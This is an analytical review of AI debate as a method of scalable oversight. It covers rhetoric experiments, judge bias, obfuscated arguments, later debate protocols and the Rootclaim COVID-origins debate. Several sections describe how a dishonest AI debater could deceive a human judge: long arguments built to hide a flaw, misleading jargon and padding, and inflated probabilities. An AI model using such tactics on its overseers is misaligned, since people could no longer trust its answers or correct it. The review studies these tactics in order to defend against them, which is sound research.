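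A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged from the plain debate. An honest debater was therefore replying to the original version of its opponent's argument, and could not point out fallacies or translate jargon in the rewritten one. AI debate relies on opponents attacking each other's statements, so the experiment shows the effect of rhetoric only when it goes unchallenged.

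Judges might have resisted the manipulation better if an opponent had pointed it out. Of the 297 people who judged manipulated debates, 88 correctly said afterwards which side was more biased. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who notice a trick may resist it, although some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. Few judges noticed the manipulation without help. They reported some bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the plain ones. Being familiar with the type of bias did not protect them, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

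Judges were right in about 51% of the plain debates and about 52% of the manipulated ones. Since the manipulations helped the true side as often as the false one, overall accuracy was unlikely to change much. But 51% is barely better than chance and far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, so even the plain debates gave the truth almost no advantage for rhetoric to take away. The innocent suspects were chosen for looking guilty, and the debaters followed a prepared plan of arguments instead of searching for whatever would win.

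Liu and colleagues also report that judges were more accurate when the true side spoke first, by 63% to 41%. However, they fixed the speaking order within each story, and the true side spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and a diamond necklace. Among judges who explained their decisions, accuracy was highest in these two stories, which may simply have been easier. Judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but this gap may also reflect easier stories, because most of those who cited it were judging the same two. In the necklace story, judges who cited physical evidence were much more accurate than those who didn't, but in the quarterback story they were slightly less accurate.

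### Whether rhetoric cancels out

A defender of debate can reply that both sides may use rhetoric. If a dishonest debater gains from jargon, an honest one can use jargon too, which leaves the judge to compare their cases. Liu and colleagues' experiment can't test this reply, because they never manipulated both sides of the same debate.

An example makes the assumption behind the reply clear. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time when both debaters speak plainly, and rhetoric moves the judge 8.6 points towards whoever uses it. If the two effects add, the judge's accuracy is as follows.

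| | False side speaks plainly | False side uses rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| **True side speaks plainly** | 60% | 51.4% |
| **True side uses rhetoric** | 68.6% | 60% |

When both sides use rhetoric, the judge's accuracy returns to 60%. When only the false side does, the honest debater goes from winning 20 more debates per hundred than it loses to winning about three more, so training would reward honesty only weakly. The confidence interval for this drop in accuracy runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, which would leave the judge right between 57.1% and 45.8% of the time. At the low end of that range, training would reward lying.

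The table also shows that rhetoric gains a debater 8.6 points whatever the other does, so training would push both debaters towards it. Even if the effects on the verdicts cancelled out exactly, the developer would end up with a model that pads its answers and uses jargon. A developer can limit the length of a debater's statements, but a rule against misleading emphasis is harder to write.

The 60% in the bottom right-hand corner is an assumption, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Rhetoric on both sides might distract the judge from the evidence. If the judge decided half the debates on style alone, and found the two styles equally attractive, they would be right in 50% of those debates and 60% of the others. Overall accuracy would fall to 55%, even though neither side had gained an advantage.

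The honest debater may also have less freedom to use rhetoric. It can write at length, but it can't argue fallaciously. If the rhetoric it can use were only half as effective as its opponent's, accuracy would be 60 − 8.6 + 4.3, or 55.7%. But if the honest debater can reply, it might show the judge exactly where a fallacious argument fails. Using the fallacy would then hurt the false side, and accuracy could rise above 60%.

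To find out, researchers would have to run all four combinations in the table on the same questions, and let each debater read and answer what its opponent had actually written. They would need questions on which plain debate already gets judges clearly above chance, and would have to run each question in both speaking orders. They would compare judges' accuracy when both sides use rhetoric with their accuracy when neither does, and check whether rhetoric helps the false side more than the true one.

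This would take many more judges than Liu and colleagues had. An experiment needs roughly 1,500 judgments in each of its two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%, even if every judgment is independent. AI judges could supply that many in an afternoon, but their weaknesses may differ from people's. Researchers would still need enough human judges to check whether the two groups respond to rhetoric in the same way.

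## Arguments too long to check and questions without data

In the small trials that Mazur looked back on in 1993, experts who had to write precise statements ended up disagreeing about very little. His third lesson was that existing knowledge had never been enough to settle the few claims they still disputed, usually because nobody had suitable data. Mazur expected judges to reach the same conclusion and keep reporting that a question was "not answerable with the current state of knowledge". Verdicts that predictable make judges largely unnecessary, and Mazur wrote that if he were designing the court again he would leave them out and have a referee help the two sides list what they agreed on and what they didn't.

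A handful of trials can't support a conclusion that strong. Somebody also has to establish that the data are missing. In Mazur's trials this became apparent "to us", so the organizers did some judging themselves. When money is at stake, a manufacturer has an obvious reason to say that nobody knows yet. If its critics reply that the evidence is ample, an official given a list of disagreements still has to work out who is right. AI debate needs a judge in any case, because training turns the judge's verdict into a reward.

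Mazur doesn't mention any dispute that stayed open because an argument was too long to follow, but anyone supervising a very capable AI system should expect that problem. Irving and colleagues give an example of each obstacle. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. A proof may run to thousands of pages in a field the judge has never studied, but debaters can still argue about it usefully because it contains everything they need. One debater says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, the other defends the lemma, and they keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns an inference simple enough for the judge to check.

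### Ten choices for 1,024 steps

Suppose one debater, the proposer, claims that an account holds £50,000 after 1,024 transactions. The true balance is £49,000, and the judge has no time to add up the ledger. The rules require the proposer to state the balance after transaction 512. If that figure is wrong, there is a mistake in the first half of the ledger; otherwise there is one in the second half. The opponent picks the half it disputes, the proposer states the balance at the middle of that half, and the opponent picks again.

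Each choice halves the number of transactions in dispute, from 1,024 to 512 and so on, so after ten choices only one remains. By then the proposer has committed to the balances before and after that transaction, and the judge checks a single sum. A ledger of a million transactions would take twenty choices.

Irving and colleagues used halving to illustrate a more general theorem. A judge working alone can settle questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the question's size, such as its square. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. With two debaters and enough turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with limited memory but unlimited time. Finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is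 one example. A novice can't see which move is best, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

The theorem holds only under optimal play, meaning that both debaters make the best possible move at every turn, however much computation that takes. It also requires a judge who applies a fixed procedure without error, though the designer can choose that procedure to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained systems to reach all of PSPACE.

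In the ledger example, optimal play is easy because the opponent can add up the transactions and see which half is wrong. In other problems, the opponent may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that dishonest human debaters could often exploit this by making an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate.

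Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding any. A dishonest proposer claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no factor below some number *X* and no prime factor above *X*. The proposer chooses *X* so that a factor is about equally likely to lie on either side. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but if it could reliably tell which, and keep doing so as the ranges narrowed, it could factor the number.

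Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for supporting a false conclusion. The proposer picks some statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims that *A* is true and that if *A* is true, the conclusion is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false because the conclusion is false. If *A* is false, only the first claim is false, since logicians count an "if" statement with a false premise as true. The proposer defends both claims in the same way, using new statements, which makes four claims, then eight. After ten rounds it has 1,024 claims, all equally likely to be the single false one.

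The opponent can now only guess which half to dispute. It has to guess right ten times in a row to reach the flaw, a 1 in 1,024 chance, and otherwise the liar wins. A developer would have to run about 710 debates on the same question to have an even chance of catching the flaw. Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer who can run that many checks doesn't need a debate. Each debater could write out its whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read all of it.

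A judge can't rely on an opponent who says that one of the claims must be wrong but can't say which, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. The judge can't use length to tell sound arguments from flawed ones either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments about physics puzzles and found about 30 claims in less than half of each. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. They thought a judge might learn to distrust the RSA argument because it looks so unlike the honest one, but they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments about the physics puzzles.

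They could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. That is strong evidence that the tactic isn't limited to cryptography, but weaker evidence that nobody could find the flaws. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find them, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

The difficulty is partly that experts cannot always justify their judgments in steps a layperson can check. An engineer who has inspected hundreds of bridges may be right to be 90% sure that a crack is harmless, yet be unable to give such a justification. A science court would have reduced this problem by using judges from neighbouring fields, who share some of the engineer's concepts and so need a shorter argument. A person judging an AI system may share far fewer concepts with it.

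### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make the proposer write out every step in advance, as in the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first posted in 2023). The opponent reads all the steps and points to one that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. In an argument of 1,024 steps, the opponent has to make 1,024 easy checks instead of ten difficult choices, so no flawed step goes unchecked.

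"Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater have a manageable amount of work. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would need just to solve the problem, and it wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

These guarantees require that a person with enough time can check the whole argument step by step, and that the debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about each step. The basic version also requires that human judgments never vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a second theorem for judgments that differ from person to person. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The proposer excludes a study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods.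 If the opponent objects, the judge polls human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

The second theorem requires the final answer to be insensitive to small errors in these shares. If every share moves by at most one percentage point, the probability of a given answer may move by at most *K* points. An average over many people's answers easily meets this condition. A question such as whether an odd number of people said yes fails it badly, because one changed answer reverses the result. The number of judgments needed grows with the square of *K* and stays constant as the argument gets longer. Even with *K* equal to 1, though, the protocol specifies millions of judgments about one disputed step. Constants in proofs of this kind are often much larger than a practical system would need, but the theorem doesn't show that a few raters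 would be enough.

The greater difficulty is that the proposer must write out an argument that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later explanation of the problem, notes that an AI system may have an argument that is short in its own terms but far too long to write out in a form people can check. The paper therefore treats the short version as a guide for exploring the long one, which brings back the problem of choosing which parts to examine.

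### Putting a probability on every claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to exploring only part of the argument, but no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw. They give the debaters different jobs. The prover makes the case, and the estimator says how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
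2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how the truth of one bears on the others.
4. A program draws true-or-false answers at random from those probabilities and works out what they imply for the larger claim.
5. The prover chooses one smaller claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
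6. At the last level, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

At each level, the prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and gains if the estimator was wrong in that direction but loses if it was wrong in the other. Suppose the estimator gives the last claim a probability of 0.9, and the prover says this is too high. The prover gains 0.9 if the judge finds the claim false and loses 0.1 if the judge finds it true. If such claims are true nine times in ten, the gains and losses cancel out on average. The estimator's payoff is the reverse of the prover's, so an accurate estimator loses nothing on average.

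The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches a draw from the estimator's opening probability. This encourages correct answers because a good estimator gives them higher probabilities. The stakes rise at each level so that a truthful prover can recover at the end whatever it lost earlier to a lying estimator.

Now suppose the prover offers 1,024 claims, all at one level for simplicity. One is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 1,023 in 1,024 and the whole argument a probability of zero, because it knows that one claim fails. These figures are consistent and accurate. The prover can't name a claim and show that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, so it gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

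But if all 1,024 claims are true, a dishonest estimator can give the same figures. It is completely wrong about the conclusion but wrong by only 1 in 1,024 about each claim, so the prover gains almost nothing by exposing the error in any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by restricting the arguments a prover can usefully make. They call an argument stable, with parameter *ρ*, if the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing when each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong.

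Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate a stable argument with a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn the majority, an error would have to affect a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so *ρ* = 4. An argument that needs all of its 1,024 claims to hold has *ρ* = 1,024. Mathematical proofs are often like this, and they suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and keep the debate for less exact evidence.

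Their main theorem guarantees an honest prover a positive average payoff against any estimator if the prover can answer every smaller claim and has at least one stable way of breaking up the problem. It also shows that some estimator with comparable computing power can keep a dishonest prover's payoff low, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol therefore rejects a correct argument when it is unstable, which makes the method less useful but doesn't let false answers through.

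The theorem also requires that the human judge be right about the last claim, and that every correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", have a proof that someone could check with access to human judgments. The number of claims at each level must be small, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be misled on a particular one.

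The theorem also leaves much to training. It shows that a suitable estimator exists for each fixed prover, but the proof's method for constructing one needs the true answers, so developers can't run it and would have to hope that ordinary training finds the estimator. They would also have to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, because the result concerns an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds.

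The conditions for that equilibrium result are strict. When *ρ* is 4 and the argument has three levels, the theorem guarantees that the prover is right more than 95% of the time only if each condition on the argument fails on no more than about 4 questions in 100,000. Training might work under looser conditions, but the proof doesn't cover them.

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the protocol on long reasoning tasks whose answers they could check. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

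### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits, each a 0 or a 1, a human judge has to read in a debate. In its protocol, the proposer writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the opponent either accepts them all or disputes one. If there are 1,024 steps, the judge reads ten bits to learn which step is disputed, then three more to check that step's result against its two inputs, for a total of 13.

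In general, the number of bits the judge must read is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps in the computation, plus three. It can't fall below the logarithm of the input's length if the answer depends on every part of the input, and letting the judge choose bits at random barely helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge would need to read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, whatever the problem. Their formula gives somewhat more for long computations, but even a trillion steps would require only about 43.

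The result covers every problem that debate can settle in the 2018 theorem, and it makes the same generous assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An opponent who can always find the flaw can direct the judge to it in 13 bits, but one who can't find it in an obfuscated argument doesn't know which ten bits to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. Reading a bit is also simpler than deciding whether a study has a serious flaw.

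### Sampling claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate can handle. The proposer breaks its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The opponent can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and the proposer loses if the objection is correct. Otherwise the opponent picks a smaller claim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches one the judge can check.

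Suppose the proposer lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting some statistical assumption, when in fact fewer than half do. At least 17 of the listed papers must then be false examples, so an opponent who picks one at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one. If the proposer lists only 50 papers, a single false example would reverse the majority, and a random pick might find it only 1 time in 50. The opponent can instead win by pointing out how fragile the claim is.

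Each further level multiplies the opponent's chance of catching a false answer by at least 1/*ρ*. With *ρ* = 4 and two levels, the opponent has at least a 1 in 16 chance of catching it in a single debate, and about a 99% chance of catching it at least once in 72 debates. Checking every claim at the bottom level would mean reading 99 × 99, or 9,801, claims.

In theory, this clearly improves on prover-estimator debate. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Each debater's honest strategy is also its best choice whatever the other does, and developers can write down the opponent's strategy as a calculation. An honest proposer always wins if it can solve every claim it might have to defend, it can find a sufficiently stable argument, everyone agrees on the rule for combining the smaller claims (such as a majority vote), and the judge answers the last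 claim correctly.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better. If an argument depends on 1,024 different claims all being true, any method that is right at least 90% of the time must consult human judgment at least 820 times. This total includes the opponent's predictions of what a person would say, so the result is consistent with the earlier protocol in which the opponent checks all 1,024 steps and the judge checks one.

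The limit applies when the debaters can ask what a person would judge but can't inspect how the person reaches that judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like computer code, though some weaker knowledge of how people judge might help. According to Li and colleagues, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers another route, in which a single prover can convince the judge without an opponent if the conclusion survives errors in a small share of the human judgments, or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition again favours arguments that don't depend on any one claim.

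### When nobody has the data

All these protocols rely on the judge to answer a small final question correctly, and a judge with systematic errors may not. The answer may also be unavailable. If the missing £1,000 in the ledger comes down to transaction 700, and a fire has destroyed the receipt, no rule for choosing halves will recover it. A protocol also can't supply the results of an experiment that nobody has run. Two debaters might reduce a dispute about radiation to the number of cancers caused by a very low dose, and the judge would have no data to check their answers against. The debate would still show an official which experiment mattered, but a protocol that requires a winner discards that information and rewards one debater for an unsupported answer.

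Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would admit when they don't know something and defend that admission. A debater that says a game of Go will last too long to settle in 100 moves can defend the claim by trying to delay defeat for 100 moves, and its opponent can refute it by winning sooner. If a debater says that nobody has measured something, its opponent can refute this by producing the measurement. It is harder to settle whether existing data are good enough. Irving and colleagues noted that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice an unjustified plea that the opponent couldn't refute.

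A judge could report a probability instead of a winner. In an experiment for *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), an AI judge voted by giving each answer a probability. It could also request more rounds, up to a limit, if it needed more information. But it was told in its instructions that one answer was correct, so it could express doubt about which answer that was, though not about whether anyone had the evidence to choose.

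Stating probabilities changes debaters' incentives only if the reward uses those probabilities properly. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim with a 98% probability of being true, where an honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. They propose a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes. One such rule scores each debater by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater scores about 2 points more than the honest one on the 98 that are true, but about 10.6 points less on the two that are false.

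The same rule can reward a debater for saying that nobody knows. Suppose one debater puts the probability that a food additive is safe at 95%, and a cautious debater says the evidence supports no more than 50%. Because nobody knows the answer, the rule uses the judge's probability instead and gives each debater the score it would get on average if that probability were right.

| Judge's probability that the additive is safe | Debater with the higher score | Lead |
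|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cautious | 0.83 |
| 70% | Cautious | 0.24 |
| 90% | Confident | 0.35 |

A judge who had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" would choose "safe" even at a probability of 51%, giving the confident debater a full win. Under the scoring rule, that debater comes out ahead only if the judge's probability of "safe" exceeds about 78%.

A probability near 50%, however, can mean either that the judge knows nothing about the question or that many good studies conflict. Ignorance can also justify a different number. If 99 additives in 100 are safe, a judge who has learned nothing about this one should say 99%. The science court's verdict of "no basis for a finding" would have been clearer than a single number, and its judges could also have suggested research that might help.

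A judge can convey this with two more numbers. Suppose it gives a probability of 30% that the additive causes cancer, and a proposed study would detect the effect 80% of the time if it exists and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result would raise the probability to 87%, and a negative one would lower it to 8%. If the judge reports all three figures, an official can see that the question is open and that this study would do much to settle it. If fifty good studies already conflicted, one more would barely change the 30%. Until somebody runs the study, though, nobody can score the 30%, so a developer can't use such questions to tell a good judge from a bad one.

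## Whether the judge is competent and neutral

A science court's judges had to understand a dispute without having already taken a side in it. Richard Talbott thought almost nobody could do both. Jurs quotes his objection that people competent to follow the technical issues have probably already formed "rather clear and firmly held views". Dorothy Nelkin also doubted that anyone could find judges with no predisposition. Most people who have no opinion on the toxicology of a food additive lack one because they don't know any toxicology.

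AI debate has the same difficulty. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) name biased judgement and limited expertise as two of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. A developer can at least measure both by giving judges questions with known answers and asking for their opinions before and after a debate.

### Judges from a neighbouring field

Kantrowitz's remedy was to choose judges from a neighbouring field, who would have less to defend than specialists. Jurs explains that they would also not need to learn basic science for each case. Supporters of expert courts added that a judge who stayed on the bench would gradually learn several fields. But that experience weakens the remedy, because a judge who has decided five cases about radiation will have opinions about the sixth.

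Some arithmetic shows when the remedy makes sense. Suppose every specialist arrives 90% sure of one answer, and a hearing is persuasive enough to make an undecided specialist 80% sure of the truth. A specialist who starts on the wrong side will still be about 69% sure of the wrong answer afterwards, so the hearing changes no specialist's verdict and specialists are right exactly as often as before. Now suppose a neighbour starts undecided, follows less of the argument, and ends up on the right side 70% of the time. The specialist is the better judge only if the field's existing opinion is right more than 70% of the time.

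A science court was meant for questions on which experts disagreed, so a specialist picked at random might do little better than a coin toss. This favours Kantrowitz's preference for undecided judges from neighbouring fields. But when specialists nearly all agree, as biologists did about evolution in the Kansas case, such a judge would be worse than almost any specialist.

Scientists from neighbouring fields may already have taken a side, however. A chemist may know little about reactor engineering and still have strong feelings about nuclear power. Scientists in every discipline had political opinions about the disputes of the 1970s, so choosing a judge from a different discipline would not have avoided those opinions.

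Barry Casper thought the court didn't need scientific judges. According to Jurs, Casper complained that the Task Force assumed officials could not weigh scientific facts even in decisions that required no technical background. He also thought that involving the public earlier would make expert judges unnecessary. The second claim is about who should have a say, which no experiment on accuracy can settle. Experiments on AI debate are relevant to the first, because most of their human judges are laypeople. Those in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right 88% of the time, and those who read Liu and colleagues' plain detective debates were right 51%. Laypeople can evidently judge well when somebody shows them a genuine quotation that settles the matter, but Casper's claim is much less convincing when the evidence needs interpreting.

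### The Rootclaim debate

Two judges with scientific training heard a private debate over the origin of COVID-19, a subject outside their specialities. Saar Wilf, founder of Rootclaim, a project that estimates the probability of disputed claims, argued that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, who had no debating experience, argued that it had passed to people from animals. The stake was $100,000.

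Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* recounts how the contestants advertised for judges on a forum for the blog's readers. They agreed on Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a doctorate from Stanford and a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work.

Letting both parties approve the judges is a practical way to get neutral ones, since neither party will accept somebody known to favour the other. But it only works if both parties want the debate to happen. Wilf had also been trying to arrange a debate with a different opponent, and those arrangements were still stalled.

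The judges had much more help than a jury gets. Ten days before each of the three rounds, the contestants shared their slides and the judges sent written questions. The contestants replied two days before the round. During the round, they made opening statements of about 90 minutes and then answered further questions in shorter exchanges. Both judges decided for Miller.

The judges also had to do some of the advocates' work. To estimate how often such a pandemic starts naturally, one judge apparently took the rate of six new human coronaviruses in twenty years from Miller's slides and the rate of five influenza pandemics in a century from Wilf's. The judge multiplied the two rates, 0.3 and 0.05, to get about 1.5% a year. The judge called this a gross simplification, but thought it reasonable because the contestants had discussed the question so little. A layperson would probably not have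 attempted the estimate, but neither contestant could challenge it during the debate.

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that when the judges could not tell who was right, they settled on "some average of the two" positions. Wilf wrote that Rootclaim had deliberately given its opponent's hypothesis generous odds, while Miller had given extreme ones. Suppose one side says a piece of evidence favours a laboratory leak by 10 to 1, and the other says it favours an animal origin by 1,000 to 1. A judge who splits the difference by taking the geometric mean will favour an animal origin by 10 to 1 without examining either argument. If the second side had also said 10 to 1, the judge would have called it even, so splitting the difference rewards exaggeration.

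It is uncertain whether these judges did this. A judge who found Miller more convincing would also end up near Miller's numbers, and Wilf had just lost $100,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Miller also persuaded the blog's author that the wildest odds attributed to him were a joke. To find out, somebody would have to show several judges the same arguments and change only the stated odds.

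Nobody can confirm whether the verdict was right either. SAGO, which advises the World Health Organization, could not say conclusively where the virus came from, but considered an animal origin the best-supported hypothesis. Its report is quoted in an article by researchers on the virus's emergence, carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The verdict agrees with the best available opinion, and the debate is good evidence that two careful people from outside a field can work through a long technical dispute. But at $10,000 for each pair of judges, a thousand such debates would cost $10 million.

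### What judges gained in early experiments

In the first experiments with lay judges, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long stories. A year later, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues obtained their 88% in the same kind of setting. In their experiments, people judged better than AI models under every procedure, including consultancy.

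In 2024 Kenton and colleagues removed the information gap from some of their tests and used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. Without the information gap, debate rarely did much better than letting the judge answer alone. It could also make the judge less accurate, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when the judge and debaters were the same model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* interprets this as a sign that debate works best with a moderate gap in ability.

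This would fit Kantrowitz's proposal, in which the judges would have been slightly less expert than the advocates. But Kenton and colleagues' judges differed from the debaters in ability, not in prior commitments, so their results don't show whether judges from neighbouring fields are less biased.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

In 2025, Rahman and colleagues directly studied judges' prior commitments. They grouped human and AI judges by whether their beliefs were mainstream or sceptical, then had them assess controversial claims. Debate did better than consultancy. The AI judges were more accurate than the human judges, and AI judges given a persona did best.

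In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published a larger experiment on the same question, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five conditions and arranged for about half of each group to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate, and then chose again.

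Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. These figures are consistent with 92 people, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. A gain that large would be unlikely if debate had no effect (*p* = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, but people became more confident.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive than the gain. A group of 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right roughly one time in twelve. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. If debate only made people who were wrong doubt their answers and guess, accuracy would rise towards 50% even if nobody understood the argument. The researchers did find that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. Even so, the experiment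 is better evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it leads people to true ones.

Confidence after the debate helped predict whether a judge was right. When the researchers pooled these judges with those from a group condition, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. In Liu and colleagues' detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Confidence is probably a better guide when people judge facts than when they judge suspects chosen for looking guilty, but two experiments are too few to be sure.

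The AI judges began from a very different position.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. The facts were probably in the training data of most of these models, so a debate could add little. After the debates, every model except Gemma was much more accurate than the people. A developer who wanted the most accurate judge for these questions would pick one of the models, even one that debate had made slightly less accurate. The table offers little guidance on choosing a judge for questions whose answers were not in the training data.

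The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold the false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% before a debate to 8.1% after it, even though it had heard the truth defended, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges had been told both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, and a model may give priority to either instruction. The results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they weigh evidence. They do not justify the unqualified "Do Not" in the paper's title, and the researchers themselves call the AI results mixed.

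### Judges who defer

An ignorant judge isn't necessarily neutral, because people who cannot follow an argument tend to trust whoever is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received the model's suggestions for checking its answer.

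GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The people who checked its work were right 74% of the time without suggested questions and 73% with them, so they could have done as well by always agreeing with it. Online research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. They found so little partly because the suggested questions were often unhelpful. Experts considered only 39% of them likely to lead a beginner towards the model's mistake.

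Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. The researchers suspect that participants relied on their own knowledge when they could and accepted the model's answers for the rest. This strategy raises the score, but people using it aren't checking the model on questions they can't answer themselves.

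None of this tests a full debate. When two copies of the same model disagree, the judge can defer to the model only if the judge knows which answer the model would normally give. In a format with a proposer and a critic, the judge always knows this, because the proposer's solution is the model's own answer.

### Judges who check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used that format and found that the format's success depended on what the judge did with the criticism. The measure was macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

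| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checks, without a critic | Judge checks, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

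The judge tested the critic's objection in the pairings where debate helped, but only summarized it in the others, and in one of those it nearly stopped checking. For debate to help, the critic also had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better.

The researchers' conclusion that debate needs both a better critic and a judge who checks is sensible, but their experiment can't show which condition matters more, because in all five pairings the two held together or failed together. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, and a simpler version cut the larger Qwen pairing's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

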